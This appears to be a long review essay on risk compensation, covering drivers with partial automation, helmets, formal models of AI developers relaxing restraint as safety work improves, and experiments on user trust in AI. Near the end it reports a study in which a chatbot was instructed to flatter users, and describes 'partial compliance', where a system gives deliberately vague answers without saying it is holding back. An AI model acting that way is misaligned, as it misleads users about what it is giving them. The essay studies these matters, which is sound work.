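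When the researchers also took parking tickets into account, the link appeared only in car models with many parking tickets. They interpret these tickets as a sign that a model's drivers tend to break rules, and conclude that warning systems make such drivers speed more. This is plausible, but the data are for car models, not individual drivers. A model could have many tickets of both kinds because some of its owners park illegally and others drive fast. The analysis also used each model's total number of parking tickets, which depends partly on how many of the cars are on the road and how often their owners park in cities. Cars with warning systems are probably newer too, and the researchers did not adjust for the age of the car or the driver.

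More drivers can now use partial automation, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but they must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The best evidence on how people respond comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the chance of a driver seeming disengaged more than doubled over a month with Volvo's system. Drivers who had got used to the system were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

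IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further studies. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than off. Three groups drove with different versions of the software. Two became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted for more than 30% of the time it had the system on throughout the month.

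These studies compare the same people with and without the system, so differences between careful and careless drivers can't explain the results. However, drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may prefer quiet stretches of road, where a glance at a phone is less dangerous. This choice is less likely to explain why distraction grew over the month in some groups. Boredom may explain part of the change, because a driver with little to do may look for a distraction without believing that the road has become safer.

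The second study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot as they drove about 12,000 miles with it. Autopilot monitored attention by checking for hands on the steering wheel and displayed a reminder when it detected none. If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated and the car could eventually slow to a stop. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but escalations fell by 64%.

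The drivers looked away from the road and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder, because they had learned how little the system required. The escalations alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive. A programmer who approves every request from an AI agent within a second would also appear fully cooperative in the logs.

It is harder to say whether this distraction causes crashes. IIHS (2024) compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither, and cars that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. Partial automation may not explain the extra reduction, which was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The extra reduction was also greatest in the dark, and the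 cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

IIHS concludes that there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The reason can't be determined from the data, which don't include whether the system was on. Distraction may have offset a real safety benefit, or the benefit may have been small to begin with. The US crash investigator NTSB has examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Two crashes are too few to estimate an average effect, but they show that people can die when neither the system nor the driver responds to a hazard.

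The difference between emergency braking and partial automation matters for risk compensation. Emergency braking does nothing until a crash is close, and most drivers leave it on. Partial automation works all the time and lets drivers turn their attention to other things. Its design may also matter. Some systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others stop steering, and IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that sharing control could reduce inattention.

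### Why counting studies misleads

The helmet count of 18 to 2 looks decisive, but it would be possible even if helmets made every wearer less careful. Imagine equal numbers of careful and careless cyclists. Without helmets, the careful ones take 10 risks per 100 km and the careless ones 20. Now 80% of the careful cyclists and 20% of the careless ones put on helmets, and each of them responds by taking 20% more risks. The wearers average

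0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 14.4

risks per 100 km, and the others average

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18.

If every helmet wearer takes 20% more risks than before they wore one, but wearers still take 20% fewer than other cyclists, a survey comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that there is no risk compensation. Ten more surveys of the same kind would add ten studies to the count against risk compensation, all with the same error.

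With PrEP, the bias tends to run in the opposite direction, because people often start it when their risk is already rising. Helmet studies could therefore find no effect and PrEP studies find one even if people respond to both protections in the same way. Reviewers can't correct this by pooling the two sets of studies.

Counting studies also treats a result that isn't statistically significant as evidence of no effect. If helmets had a small effect and each of 23 well-designed studies had a one-in-five chance of detecting it, about 18 would miss it on average. This probably didn't happen with helmets, since ten studies found that wearers behaved more safely, but it could well happen in experiments on 27 or 35 people. An estimate of the effect's size, with its uncertainty interval, is more useful than a count because it shows how large an effect is still consistent with the data.

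The studies are also not independent of each other. One laboratory produced both studies that supported risk compensation among cyclists, and overlapping teams ran all three experiments that measured changes in speed. af Wåhlberg and Dorn found that different researchers had analysed some of the same US crash data, so earlier reviews seemed to rest on more evidence than they did.

It makes more sense to give most weight to studies outside the laboratory in which researchers decided who got the protection. There are few, and most found little or no risk compensation: the Norwegian experiment with cyclists who were new to helmets, the antibody trial, and the field experiments on masks. They mostly measured quick responses to simple protections, so they do not establish what happens when people rely on a protection for months.

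### Where positive findings cluster

The clearest evidence of risk compensation comes from studies of partial automation in cars, which meets all four conditions for it. Drivers can see that the automation is working, many come to trust it, and they can easily look away from the road. They also benefit immediately, because they can answer a message with no extra effort, whereas a cyclist who feels safer in a helmet has to pedal harder to go faster.

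People's beliefs about a protection seem to matter too. In one survey in the mask review, people who took more personal precautions also went out more, a link partly explained by a belief that one precaution can safely replace another. The students who went to the most risky events were also those who thought that testing protected them. These are only correlations from questionnaires. A simple test would be to ask people what they think a protection covers, then check whether those who overestimate it take more risks.

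There is weaker evidence that compensation is concentrated among people who already take risks, as the Israeli study suggests. If so, the average change across all users could be close to zero even when a minority changed a great deal, as PrEP may have changed the behaviour of a few men with many partners.

An AI agent that does most of a programmer's work and asks for occasional approval is more like a partly automated car than a helmet. Like the car, it takes over a tedious task, works well most of the time and leaves a person to watch for rare failures. Evidence about helmets is therefore a poor basis for assuming that the programmer will keep watching.

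## Models of how AI developers respond to better safety

The arithmetic in the opening section took the growth in risky acts as given. Several researchers have instead derived it from the goals of the companies and countries that build AI. Their models can show which facts about a developer determine whether better safety leads to less harm, but not how large the offset is, because they contain no data on how developers behave.

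### One developer with no rivals

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simplest model. An AI system either causes a catastrophe that ends humanity or works safely. People outside the company do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer sees this and chooses *C*, which combines how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of survival is

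*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*),

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Survival is certain when *C* is zero. It falls as *C* grows, but more slowly when *S* is large.

The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there isn't. Here *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the system than a catastrophe. Trammell measures *C* by its benefit to the developer, so each extra unit of *C* adds one unit to the payoff. The expected payoff is

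exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in *C* has two effects on this. It raises the payoff if all goes well by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit, and it lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S* per unit. The developer gains by raising *C* until the two are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. Its best choice is therefore

*C* = *S* − *k*,

or zero if *S* is below *k*. The table shows the results when *k* is 1. The last two columns add an upper limit of 3 on *C*.

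| Safety work (*S*) | Best *C*, no limit | Survival | Best *C*, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With no limit, safety work always makes catastrophe more likely once *S* exceeds 1. If the developer had kept *C* at 1 when *S* doubled from 2 to 4, survival would have risen from 61% to 78%. Instead, the developer tripled *C* and survival fell to 47%, an offset of about 180%.

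This happens because the developer has something to lose even if it builds nothing. When *C* is small, *k* makes up most of the payoff, and the developer protects it by being cautious. As safety work makes larger systems worth building, *k* becomes a smaller share of the payoff, and the developer accepts more risk to gain the rest.

If *k* is zero, the developer doubles *C* whenever *S* doubles, and survival stays at 37% regardless of how much safety work is done. The increase in *C* fully offsets the safety work, as in Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, but here the offset comes from a trade-off between risk and benefit, not from a target level of risk. If *k* is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, *C* grows more slowly than *S* and safety work raises survival.

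Trammell's aviation example makes the result less strange. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Safer planes persuaded people to fly, which made the first fatal airline accidents possible.

Whether safety work is harmful in this model depends on whose goals count. As *S* rises from 1 to 2 to 4, the developer's expected payoff, measured by its own values, rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9. Trammell's advice assumes a reader who wants only to maximise the chance of survival. Someone who shares the developer's view of AI's benefits would welcome the extra safety work, while someone who bears the risk and gets few of the benefits would have reason to fear it.

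### Developers who are not holding back

The limit of 3 changes the result because a developer that has reached it can't do more in response to further safety work. From then on survival is exp(−3/*S*), which rises with *S* but doesn't return to 61% until *S* reaches 6. Safety work therefore lowers survival at first, because the developer responds by doing more, and raises it only after the developer reaches the limit.

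Real developers would limit capability and deployment even if safety were no concern, because with the technology available at any given time, expanding either eventually costs more than it brings in. Trammell thinks distance from this limit may explain why risk compensation seems larger among NASCAR drivers, who can win a race by going slightly faster, than among airline pilots, who would gain little from flying recklessly.

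The main objection to applying the model to AI is that developers may not be holding back much because of safety concerns. In a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers would act very differently if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter didn't think developers were showing such restraint, and thought they might never do so. If they aren't, they have no restraint to relax when safety improves, so safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance that this would change, because developers have stronger reasons to hold back when AI systems bring greater benefits and greater dangers. Both were writing in 2024, and companies' release records could be checked to see whether developers now hold models back.

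The restraint condition is a better guide than the model's exact numbers, but *C* combines two decisions that a company can make separately: how powerful a model to train and when to release it. A company might train the most powerful model it can afford and then delay its release. Better safety couldn't lead it to train a more powerful one, but it could lead it to release the model sooner. Trammell suggests that something like this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

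Safety research can also raise the limit, because it sometimes produces techniques that make systems more capable. A developer already at full speed can then go further.

Survival also falls and then recovers under another formula Trammell suggests, *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*), though the sizes of the changes are very different. With *k* at 1 and a limit of 3 on *C*, the developer jumps from *C* = 0 to *C* = 3 as soon as *S* exceeds 1. Survival drops from 100% to 25%, then recovers to 57% when *S* is 4 and 91% when it is 30. Without a limit, the developer would have no best choice, because its expected payoff would keep rising with *C*.

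Both formulas assume that safety work makes large systems safer as well as small ones, and the backfiring depends on this assumption. Suppose that *S* is 2, so the developer has chosen *C* = 1, and someone invents a safeguard that halves the risk but works only on systems up to that size. The developer keeps *C* at 1 because a larger system would lose the safeguard, and the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%. If the safeguard halved the risk for systems of every size, the chance of survival would instead fall to 47%. Trammell therefore recommends work that protects the system a developer was going to deploy anyway, although he adds that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems.

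He also expects that in practice developers will usually compensate only partly. Restraint is often weak, and developers need time to respond, so the world is safer in the meantime.

### Mistaken beliefs and better information

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how much the safety work achieved. If the developer misjudges this, it chooses *C* based on the safety it believes it has, but survival depends on the actual safety. The table again uses *k* = 1.

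| Actual *S* | *S* the developer believes in | *C* it chooses | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |

The worst case is a developer believing in a safeguard that doesn't exist. The developer takes extra risk and gets no protection, so survival falls from 61% to 22%. A real improvement that nobody notices is the best case, because the developer gets the protection without taking extra risk. This is hard to arrange deliberately, since a developer normally has to know about a safety technique to use it.

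Exaggerating *S* by a constant factor does not change the direction of the effect. A developer that always believes *S* is twice its real value has lower survival at every level of *S*, but survival still falls as *S* grows. The direction can change if the developer misjudges how much each improvement adds. If it treats *S* as the square root of its real value, survival never drops below 78%, and safety work starts to help once *S* exceeds 4, even with no limit on *C*.

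In this model, a safeguard changes the real value of *S*, while an evaluation changes only the developer's estimate of it. If the developer believes *S* is 4 when it is 2, an accurate evaluation leads the developer to cut *C* from 3 to 1, which raises the chance of survival from 22% to 61%. Trammell therefore suggests evaluations as an alternative to safety work when developers underestimate the danger. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, similarly distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint on capabilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

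Accurate information can also lower survival, by correcting an exaggerated fear. In the last row of the table, it would make the developer triple *C*, and survival would fall from 78% to 47%. Whether evaluations help overall depends on which mistakes are common and how much they lower survival. Suppose *S* is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the developer can't tell which. Its best choice is a *C* of about 1.1, and survival averages 55%. If an evaluation reveals the true value, the developer builds nothing when *S* is 1 and chooses a *C* of 3 when *S* is 4, and average survival rises to 74%. Information helps in this example because it prevents deployment when deployment is most dangerous. It would not help if the developer ignored bad results and acted only on good ones.

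The commenter who raised the restraint condition also argued that better information helps, because when several developers can each cause a catastrophe, the most optimistic one matters most. Suppose *k* and the true value of *S* are both 1, so nobody should build anything. Five developers estimate *S* at 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Their average is right, but the two with low estimates go ahead, with *C* at 0.4 and 0.2, and survival falls from 100% to 55%. Anything that brings the estimates closer to the truth reduces this danger. The commenter thought that much of what people call technical safety work does this, because it gives developers a shared picture of how risky AI systems are and how much each safeguard helps. Such work could do good even if developers compensate heavily for safeguards.

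The effect of better information also depends on why developers and their critics disagree. Another commenter doubted that the two groups want different things and thought they mostly disagree about the size of the risk, which evidence could settle. Trammell accepted that this might be the bigger reason but also expected a difference in values, for example between people who care mainly about the next few decades and people who care about all future generations. If a developer already knows the risk and accepts it, an accurate evaluation won't change what it does.

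### Rivals

Competition gives developers a further reason to use safety improvements to increase performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies that must choose between safer systems and more capable ones. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, says that after a safety breakthrough each company could keep its performance the same and have a safer system, or build a more capable system than its rivals at the old level of risk. If some companies choose performance, the others fall behind unless they follow, and competition can cancel the entire safety benefit.

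The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which gains are prohibitively expensive. Like Trammell's developer at its limit, companies at this boundary can't offset better safety by pushing performance higher. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. If companies are fairly careful, only the largest safety improvements are sure to help.

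Modeling Cooperation considers a more than full offset, in which added risk-taking outweighs the safety gain, "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In its model, this occurs only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines which company wins. Trammell finds the same result without any rivals, but he also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability. In either model, a safeguard that fails on more powerful systems is therefore less likely to backfire if developers know it fails.

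In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) apply similar reasoning to two rival states. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In every period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy either a more capable or a safer version of the technology. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can raise the total risk until the technology reaches a certain level of safety, after which they lower it.

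This turning point comes earlier when the states are more hostile to each other, because a state that is desperate to win already deploys dangerous versions and has less restraint left to give up. Trammell's formula gives a similar pattern if rivalry lowers *k*, which it could do because going without the technology may mean living with an enemy that has it. If *k* is −1, survival is 14% when *S* is 1, 22% when *S* is 2 and 29% when *S* is 4. Rivalry makes the world much more dangerous, though it also makes safety work more reliable. It would be a mistake to encourage rivalry for that reason, because in Stafford and colleagues' model hostility never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

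Helping developers in other ways can have the same kind of reversal. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. Let *α* measure how strongly safety responds to the computing power a developer spends on it, *β* the same for performance, and *θ* how quickly higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

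2^(*α* − *θβ*).

With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, this is 1.19 when *θ* is 0.5 and 0.84 when *θ* is 1.5. Cheaper computing therefore makes identical competitors safer when *θ* is 0.5 and more dangerous when it is 1.5, even if they divide their spending as before.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies for a single developer. A small subsidy can reduce safety, because the developer uses it to compete harder. A very large one raises safety, because rivals fall so far behind that the developer no longer needs to put performance first. Subsidizing the more careful of two developers also often reduces safety if that developer is only slightly more careful than its rival. These results show that giving a careful company an advantage does not guarantee more safety if the company still has to race. They are not cases of risk compensation, because nobody has made the technology safer.

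Two models from 2026 address whether developers in a race hold back at all. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If that describes the industry, a company's decision to continue isn't evidence that it feels safe, and making it feel safer would do little to change that decision.

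*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. In the model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. A safety improvement could therefore start a race that fear had prevented, which would be risk compensation by a whole industry.

### Weak rules for downstream firms

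One company's safety work can also lead another company to do less of its own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer first brings the system to some level of safety, and the downstream firm can then make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes.

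The table shows the results when the firms split the revenue equally and all costs and prices equal 1. The rules in the second and fourth rows are examples from Laufer and colleagues.

| Minimum safety required | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 from the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
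| 1 from the downstream firm | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule that requires slightly less safety than the firms would have provided anyway can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the downstream firm must now reach the required level of 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer saves its costs, while the downstream firm loses almost all its profit.

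The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 also reduces safety, so a badly chosen rule could cut it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak rule reduces safety. In a more complex example with three downstream firms, a rule that applied only to those firms made two of the three products less safe.

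Regulating only downstream firms doesn't always reduce safety. In the third row, a strict rule of this kind doubles safety, but the downstream firm pays for most of the increase and makes no profit. Rules for both firms achieve the same safety and leave both with more profit than before. A simple promise between the firms wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the downstream firm would have earned more by cutting back.

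Trammell calls this kind of response crowding out rather than risk compensation, because one party's safety work replaces another's. For example, an AI company might weaken its own content filter because app makers are required to have filters. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A minimum standard for the company's own filter would prevent crowding out, but it wouldn't stop the company from releasing a more powerful model.

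The backfiring also depends on customers paying for safety. If they didn't, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so even a weak rule could only help. The result therefore applies most to faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, and least to harms to people who aren't customers.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further and present a philosophical argument that some safety work should be expected to do harm. Their essay, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from higher up could kill her, so a bystander shouldn't give her the chalk.

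The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI can be expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

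If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which premise a supporter of AI safety would give up. They don't extend the argument to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Unlike Trammell's result, this argument doesn't depend on anyone taking more risk in response to better safety. If AI becomes more powerful every year regardless, a measure that only delays the first failure makes that failure worse. In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader objected that people are rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI (make its goals match human ones). That objection counts against the idea that safety measures tempt developers to continue, but it doesn't answer this argument. If anything, it supports the assumption that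 AI will keep getting more powerful.

The conclusion depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that AI's power grows by one unit a year for ten years and that the danger then ends, perhaps because people stop making AI more powerful or find a reliable way to control it. The table shows the expected damage from the first failure for different yearly chances of failure, counting no failure as zero damage.

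| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of a failure within ten years | Damage proportional to power | Damage proportional to power squared | Damage proportional to power, if the danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 3.4 | 18.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 3.0 | 19.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 13.6 | 20 |

If the danger never ends, a failure will eventually happen, and each halving of the yearly chance of failure doubles the damage, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. If the danger ends after ten years and damage is proportional to power, safety measures help because they prevent some failures. If the danger still ends after ten years but damage grows with the square of power, halving the yearly chance from 20% to 10% makes things slightly worse, but reducing it to 5% makes them much better. Several of the other models also imply that a modest safety improvement can do harm even when a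 large one would help.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to resist the argument. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a failure. These are good reasons to expect a failure at some point in a long dangerous period, but they don't make one certain in a short period, and the table shows that this difference can reverse the conclusion.

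Another response is mitigation, which limits the damage when a failure happens, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation can be valuable but warn that it may change when failures happen. Suppose power grows by one unit a year and damage equals the square of power. A failure that is certain to happen in year 5 then does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average, even though the average date is the same. They concede that some measures avoid this problem. Handles on the rock face would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, so they could be worth providing.

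The remaining response, which they call holism, is that people should judge safety measures by all their consequences, including those after the first failure. In the essay's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but reduces total deaths by 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the village should be saved, but reply that the case of AI is less clear, partly because an early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one, and partly because nobody can be sure that a final catastrophe will come. The second point is reasonable, but it fits badly with the first premise, which treats failure as certain. Someone who thinks humanity may escape the final catastrophe also has reason to think that safety measures might prevent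 it.

Another reader in the forum discussion objected that the essay overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause in AI development. A pause doesn't fit the third premise, since it keeps AI from becoming more powerful before it fails. The objection limits the argument more than it refutes it, because Cappelen and colleagues are criticizing safety work that lets development continue, and they themselves mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

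The essay appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. In a related paper, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive AI. For example, scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research or succeed in aligning powerful systems. *Defending Alignment*, a published response, argues that alignment could plausibly succeed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that it still faces serious obstacles, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. The dispute matters for the climber argument because, if alignment has a good chance of success, a safety measure that delays failure may give people enough time to prevent it.

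## Experiments with AI users and with people playing developers

The models of AI developers assume that developers respond to greater safety, and experiments can measure how people respond. Few experiments on AI randomly assign a visible protection and record how much risk people then take. Many vary a label or a warning but measure only how much people say they trust the system, and people can trust a system more without checking it less. Even when researchers record choices, a mistake usually has little or no consequence for the participant. As with masks, people may also behave differently outside the laboratory.

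### Certificates and reassuring labels

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether quality checks lead people to hand an AI system more money. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: an AI system with no stated quality checks; an AI system certified by TÜV, a German inspection agency best known for checking cars; an AI system with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly; or a human.

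| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematically verified | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

Neither the investments nor the trust ratings differed significantly among the three AI advisers. But the amounts invested varied so much from person to person that the study could have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from that spread gives a 95% interval from about €3,000 less invested with the verified adviser than with the unchecked one to about €12,000 more, which would be an increase of almost a quarter.

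The money was imaginary, and investing more would not necessarily have been careless. The proof was meant to guarantee that the system respected each client's preferences about risk, which is a good reason to trust it with more money. It did not protect against losses from a falling market.

Participants were also randomly told either that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years or that it had lost 3% a year. This affected their trust much more than the quality checks had. If people gain confidence mostly from good results, an experiment that shows them a certificate once will miss most of the change in their confidence. Drivers with partial automation likewise became less attentive over weeks of use.

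In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about three situations involving AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not significantly change how people judged the situations. The study measured opinions and did not observe anyone driving.

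People can also feel safer when a system is no safer. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) studied 1,256 people using financial advice systems designed to seem more or less human. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the system more human-like trusted its competence more and saw less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew a lot, those who found it more human-like saw more risk. The study measured perceived risk and did not vary any safeguard, but it is relevant because a false sense of safety was the worst case in Trammell's model.

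### Warnings

A warning is meant to raise perceived risk, so it should make people more careful if they respond to perceived risk. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, a kind of flattery known as sycophancy.

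One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The AI label alone had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the two warnings in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

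| Outcome, compared with no banner | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right (95% interval) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to make amends (95% interval) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

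Only the first three effects are statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence, and so may offer "a false sense of protection".

The results support a weaker conclusion. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they reduced trust in the chatbot's performance. The intervals for that belief also extend beyond 0.15, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The results for making amends are stronger evidence of no effect, at least for the warning that mentions harm, where the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09. But people only reported what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check who apologised.

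If a small loss of trust barely changes what people intend to do, an equally small gain in trust from a safeguard may not change it much either. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards, since people may respond differently to reassurance than to warnings.

Warnings can reassure people. *Are You Sure?* (2026) compared three ways of alerting people to risks while they used AI agents. Only 2.7% of people given a static disclaimer noticed the risk, and more people noticed it with persistent reminders or interactive alerts. But some participants took the alerts as evidence that the system was trustworthy. An IT professional, whom the study classed as not having perceived the risk, said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". In this case, a warning seems to have produced the feeling of protection that risk compensation requires.

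*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports something similar from a survey of 52 people, some of whom read AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. The survey is too small to show how common this is. Its measure of a disclaimer's influence also looks unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.40 for the highest-rated version.

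### Whether refusals make other answers seem safe

A user who knows that an AI system refuses some requests might infer that its other answers are sound. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested a version of this idea by showing each of 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system that gave some true answers and some false ones. They randomly varied how often the system refused (never, occasionally or often) and whether it explained its refusals.

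People did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. They could tell true answers from false ones to some extent, but they were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users did not take refusals as a sign that the system was careful about when to answer.

In this experiment, the system refused because it lacked the knowledge to answer, and in some groups it added that it had too little information or that its information conflicted. Such refusals give people a good reason to trust the answers the system does give. If people don't trust the answers more because of these refusals, they seem even less likely to conclude that answers are accurate because the system refuses dangerous requests.

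But safety refusals could lead users to infer that the answers they get are safe to follow. Someone who asks how to take two medicines together, and knows that the system refuses dangerous requests, may assume it would have refused if the combination were dangerous. Participants had no reason to assume this about a system that refused only for lack of knowledge. They also rated accuracy without having to decide whether to check an answer or act on it. There appears to be no experiment that randomly varies safety refusals and then records whether people check the answers they get.

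The closest evidence on safety refusals comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 480 people imagined making requests for harmless or harmful reasons, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to use against a particular group. They then rated responses ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

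People's views on what the system should have done depended strongly on what it had done, even after the researchers accounted for the reason behind the request. This suggests that some people treat an answer as a sign that the request was acceptable. However, they may have approved of responses because they got what they wanted. The ratings also don't show whether people trusted the content of the answers.

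People reacted worst to flat refusals. They were less than half as negative about what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, in which the system gives a vague answer without usable detail and doesn't mention that it is holding back. Partial compliance may create a new risk, because a user who can't tell that an answer is deliberately incomplete might act on it as if it were complete.

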